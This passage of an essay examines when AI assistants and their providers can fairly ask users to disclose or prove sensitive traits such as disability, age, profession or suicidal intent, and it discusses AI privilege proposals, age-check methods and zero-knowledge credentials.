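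Taheri and colleagues summarise a 2003 argument by the disability scholar Ellen Samuels that the phrase "coming out" fits disability only partly, because disabled people have to disclose repeatedly, in changing situations, and often to get access. A wheelchair user who phones a restaurant may only want to know about the steps, not to express an identity. One such call is a small burden, but the burden adds up over a lifetime. Memory features reduce it, which is why many disabled users accept their risks.

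Mia Mingus, a disability justice activist, calls a related experience "forced intimacy". In a passage reproduced on Stimpunks' *Forced Intimacy*, she writes that others expect disabled people to "strip down" and "show all our cards" to get basic access. The term also covers physical contact, such as strangers pushing her wheelchair without permission, and the need to stay on close terms with people who provide help. A chatbot requires neither, but disabled users still have to describe their bodies to it to get help that other people get without disclosing anything.

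Users who must disclose a sensitive trait to get help also lose a way to deflect intrusive questions. Mingus told the Bay Area Reporter that she sometimes answers such questions about her disability with "I was attacked by a tiger." The joke works on a stranger, who doesn't need the truth, but giving an assistant a false answer leads to the wrong advice.

### Paying more and getting less

Typical users disclose plenty, but they rarely have to say anything about their bodies to get a usable answer, because the assistant's assumptions already fit them. The writer in The Mighty has a condition that makes standing for long periods risky. When a stranger on the subway told her to give up her seat because she was young, she felt she had to justify staying in it, whereas a healthy passenger could simply have stood up.

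Asking more of some people than others isn't always unfair. Tall people pay more for legroom, and few would call that an injustice. But in Kempermann and colleagues' tests, the most vulnerable clients' advice was still less safe after disclosure, which makes requiring them to disclose harder to defend.

When safety or an essential service is at stake, the argument therefore succeeds against disclosure conditions that a provider could have avoided. It doesn't show that a provider should never ask about sensitive traits.

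### The case for asking

A doctor who prescribed a drug without asking about pregnancy would be negligent, even if the doctor was trying to be tactful. Lawyers have to ask too, because clients often don't know which facts matter. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator and attorney, told News From The States that clients need to mention "things that they might have done wrong", including things they never realised were wrong. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. An AI assistant that doesn't ask leaves users to decide which facts are relevant, though they are the least able to judge.

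Generic caution can't replace asking users about sensitive traits. Advice that suits a typical user can endanger a highly vulnerable one, so a provider that never asks puts most of the danger on the people the argument against disclosure is meant to protect. Anyone who believes every user should get adequate help therefore has a reason to want providers to ask some questions.

Adults may also prefer to give up some privacy for a better answer. Anderson criticises policies that in effect tell citizens they are "too stupid to run their lives", though she accepts paternalistic rules that restrict people only slightly, such as seat belt laws. Preventing a consenting adult from telling an assistant about their bipolar disorder, or from letting it remember the diagnosis, would restrict them more than a seat belt law does, and they would lose the warning about ibuprofen.

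But people need to know the terms before they can agree to them, and many ChatGPT users don't know that it stores memories. Some also have few alternatives. Taheri and colleagues cite a review by Sannon and Forte, who found that people in marginalised groups often cannot opt out.

Finally, many people want others to know about their sensitive traits. *Un/covering*, an article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* based on interviews with people who acquired a non-apparent impairment through illness or injury, argues that openly acknowledging the impairment, or reminding others of it, helps people develop a strong and positive disability identity. Anderson also lists the freedom of gay and lesbian people "to appear in public as who they are" among the aims of real movements for equality. An assistant that answered every disclosure with "you don't need to tell me that" could suggest that there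 is something to hide.

That consideration has limits, since an assistant can't offer the recognition that friends or colleagues can, but it still counts against designs that discourage disclosure altogether. The most defensible assistant asks for sensitive information when it matters to the answer, explains why, and accepts a refusal. If the patient won't say whether they take lithium, it can still explain what to do in either case.

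### What professionals give in return

Doctors and lawyers may ask intimate questions because they owe the person confidentiality and have to act in that person's interests. Chatbot companies generally owe neither, so the comparison with them is incomplete. Christakis quotes Jennifer King's testimony to Congress that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above the business model. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit.

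Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, writing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a legal right to keep a conversation out of evidence. But in the Heppner case, Judge Rakoff refused protection because the defendant's chats with Claude weren't confidential and his lawyer hadn't directed them, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). As Roth and Wexler read the ruling, the claim of attorney-client privilege would have failed simply because Claude isn't a lawyer.

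Roth and Wexler think the judge overlooked existing law. American courts already protect some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as interpreters or accountants, if a client needs them to get legal help. The client may choose the helper. By the same reasoning, the law could protect a chat in which someone organises their facts before meeting a lawyer, but not every request for a second opinion. A separate rule covers documents that the parties themselves prepare for a lawsuit. The argument is persuasive for people in legal disputes, but it doesn't help a patient who tells a chatbot about kidney disease.

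The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would go much further, making a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would have been. A legislative committee approved it six to none. Its sponsor, Kolodin, wants the courts to work out the details because AI changes faster than a legislature can.

Robbins, a law professor, considers any such privilege premature and unworkable because existing privileges rest on duties and forms of accountability that AI companies lack. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* lists further problems. Intimacy alone has never created a privilege, and courts can demand even diaries and letters to friends. People might also route ordinary business records through a chatbot to hide them. Lawmakers would have to decide how the privilege applies to stored memories and to chats that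 mix a medical question with a recipe.

Roth and Wexler set out two theories of why privileges exist. One holds that clients wouldn't make damaging statements without protection, so courts lose little evidence by granting it. This theory doesn't fit chatbots well at present, because people already tell them about health and money without any privilege. It would fit better if users learned the risks and stopped sharing such things. The other theory is based on dignity, and holds that someone facing a legal battle should be able to talk to at least one person on their side. But a company that trains its models on the conversation or uses it to choose advertisements isn't clearly on the user's side.

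A privilege would also leave most of the exposure in place, because it would restrict only what courts can obtain. Employees could still read chats, hackers could steal them and advertising systems could use them. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that hiding chats from a court is hard to justify while the company examines them for profit. It would make sense to give the privilege only to services that accept a duty of confidentiality or can't read the conversations.

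Lawmakers could also regulate the companies directly. A New Jersey bill would impose privacy safeguards on chatbots and let people sue over harm, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation whose model the bill follows. Unlike a legal privilege, this would help users who are never involved in a court case.

### Proving your age

Sometimes the provider needs a fact for reasons other than improving the answer. Lawmakers worry most about children. About 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2025 survey cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. The report counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states this year. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, and ten of the new laws included specific rules for minors.

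The emphasis on minors has political as well as moral causes. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The bills propose widely different measures. Gluck and Fryc's classification for the Future of Privacy Forum includes bans on minors using some or all chatbots and requirements for parental controls.

JCOTS distinguishes three ways of checking age, each with an obvious weakness:

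| Method | What the user provides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A birthdate typed into a form | A child can type any year |
| Estimation | Nothing extra, because software guesses from behaviour | Some guesses are wrong, and the company has to analyse how everyone uses the service |
| Verification | A document such as a driving licence | The company or its contractor learns a name, an address and a face, and some adults have no document |

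In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as when they are active. Adults whom it wrongly treats as minors can prove their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie. Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025.

Age is rarely a sensitive trait, but proving it can expose many others. Once an identity document is linked to an account, every conversation about depression or debt has a verified name attached. The documents are also a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled age-related appeals.

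California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires extra protections, such as regular reminders to take a break, when a company knows that a user is a minor. This spares adults a compulsory age check, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out who is a minor.

The need for age checks depends on how the product treats adults. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, but little evidence so far about minors in particular. It recommends protecting all users from extreme harms and regulating features, such as designs that prolong conversations, rather than topics. If an assistant isn't designed to make anyone dependent on it, fewer of its protections require proof of age. An age check is still reasonable for sexual content, because the adult version could harm a child and adults would object to the child's version.

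For ordinary advice, it is enough for an assistant to ask the user about a relevant trait, without requiring proof. For example, it can take a teenager's age into account when discussing food without making her verify it first.

### Proving your profession

Suppose a provider blocks detailed instructions for breaking into computer systems. Security testers who are paid to find weaknesses need those instructions, but thieves can use them too. The provider can't tell the two apart by asking, because a thief can also claim to be a security tester.

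When a user's false answer would harm other people, the user's willingness to accept the risk doesn't settle the matter. The argument that users should get equally adequate help is also weaker in these cases, because typical users don't get the restricted help without proof either, and working in security seldom brings stigma. Requiring evidence is fair if the danger is real and the evidence shows what the provider needs to know.

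The choice of evidence can still be unfair. A bank's security department can easily supply a letter from an employer, but a freelancer or student can't. A journalist or activist who investigates spyware may have good reasons not to give a company their name. Providers could accept several kinds of evidence, such as a record of published work or a recommendation from a known organisation.

Requiring disclosure is much harder to justify for ordinary information. A daughter caring for her dying father may need to know his maximum morphine dose. If only verified nurses can ask, she gets worse help at a dangerous moment. According to Gluck and Fryc, some bills would go further and stop chatbots from giving advice at the level of a licensed professional in medicine, law or finance. That would do the most harm to people who can't afford a professional.

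### Signs of suicidal intent

A user who writes about wanting to die has usually done so without being asked. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, California's SB 243 and a New York law require protocols for such cases, such as showing the user a crisis line. JCOTS reports that OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths by November 2025.

An assistant should give a suicidal person a crisis line number without requiring them to disclose anything. The right number depends on the country, but the assistant can ask where the person is or list several numbers. Clinicians ask whether someone has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out because the answers change what they should do next, and an assistant has the same reason to ask. But a person who won't answer, perhaps out of fear, still needs the number and probably needs the conversation to continue, so neither should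 depend on a reply.

Providers' strongest reason to demand a user's identity is that emergency services can't visit an anonymous user. Human professionals face the same problem, and in many places therapists may break confidentiality when a patient is in immediate danger. Patients can learn that rule before they speak, but chatbot users mostly have no such chance because companies publish so little about when they pass conversations on. Christakis warns that this kind of uncertainty leads some people to censor themselves and others to reveal too much.

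Some of this year's bills would require companies to report on certain kinds of user statements. Whether this is fair depends on what the reports contain. California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without personal information. Regulators can use these counts to check whether the crisis protocols work. Reporting names would discourage people from telling the truth and give the state a register of suicidal citizens.

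A reasonable condition would let the provider act on identifying information it already has when someone is in immediate danger, under a published rule, without requiring anyone to give their name before they can talk.

### Proof of one fact without a name

Age and profession checks reveal so much because ordinary documents carry many facts at once. A bouncer who looks at a driving licence needs one of them and sees the address as well. Digital credentials can separate them:

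1. An organisation that already knows the fact, such as a passport office or a nursing register, signs a digital statement saying "over 18" or "registered nurse". The user's phone stores it.
2. The assistant's provider asks for that statement and nothing else.
3. The phone sends a proof that a trusted organisation signed the statement. With a technique called a zero-knowledge proof, it can do this without revealing the name, the document number or even the signature itself.
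4. The provider checks the proof without contacting the organisation, which therefore doesn't learn that the user wanted a chatbot.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving a website their identity. For age checks, this is clearly better than uploading a passport. The design would also let a journalist prove membership of a professional body without giving their name, if the body has enough members that membership alone doesn't identify them.

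The proof doesn't make the rest of the conversation anonymous. A user who logs in with an email address and pays by card has still identified themselves. People can also lend a phone to a younger brother, and measures to prevent this, such as a face scan each time, bring back some of the privacy risk. Adults without official documents would have nothing for the issuer to sign. They need another way to qualify, or the check will exclude people who already struggle to get help.

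Providers have no reason to ask for proof of most sensitive traits. If someone falsely claims to have kidney disease, they get a menu with less potassium, and nobody else is harmed. Demanding a medical certificate would turn a short disclosure into the kind of case that Wolff's claimant has to make.

Disabled parking permits show how certificates can cause problems for the people who need them. A permit proves one attribute without displaying a diagnosis. *Proving Disability*, a 2014 chapter by Samuels, shows how arbitrary the rules for getting one can be. Legal blindness qualified a person in 22 American states and not in the other 28. A blind passenger with a Massachusetts permit could use it on holiday in Arizona, but would lose the right to one by moving there. People with permits also still faced suspicion. A website for reporting misuse collected over 13,000 posts, and roughly 6,000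 comments concerned people who displayed a valid-looking permit but didn't seem disabled enough to the person watching.

A digital credential could let people prove a disability without onlookers scrutinizing them, but an office would still decide who qualifies as disabled. Samuels describes Terry Galloway, who wore drab clothes and smeared glasses to an appointment about hearing aids because she feared that a good haircut would make her look undeserving. People would have to go through the same kind of appointment to get the credential before they could use it privately.

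Issuers could at least stop asking once they know the answer. Samuels quotes Kay, a former concert pianist who had permanently lost her sight. The Social Security Administration had known this for seven years, but she still had to prove it every year or every six months, on a 34-page form she couldn't read.
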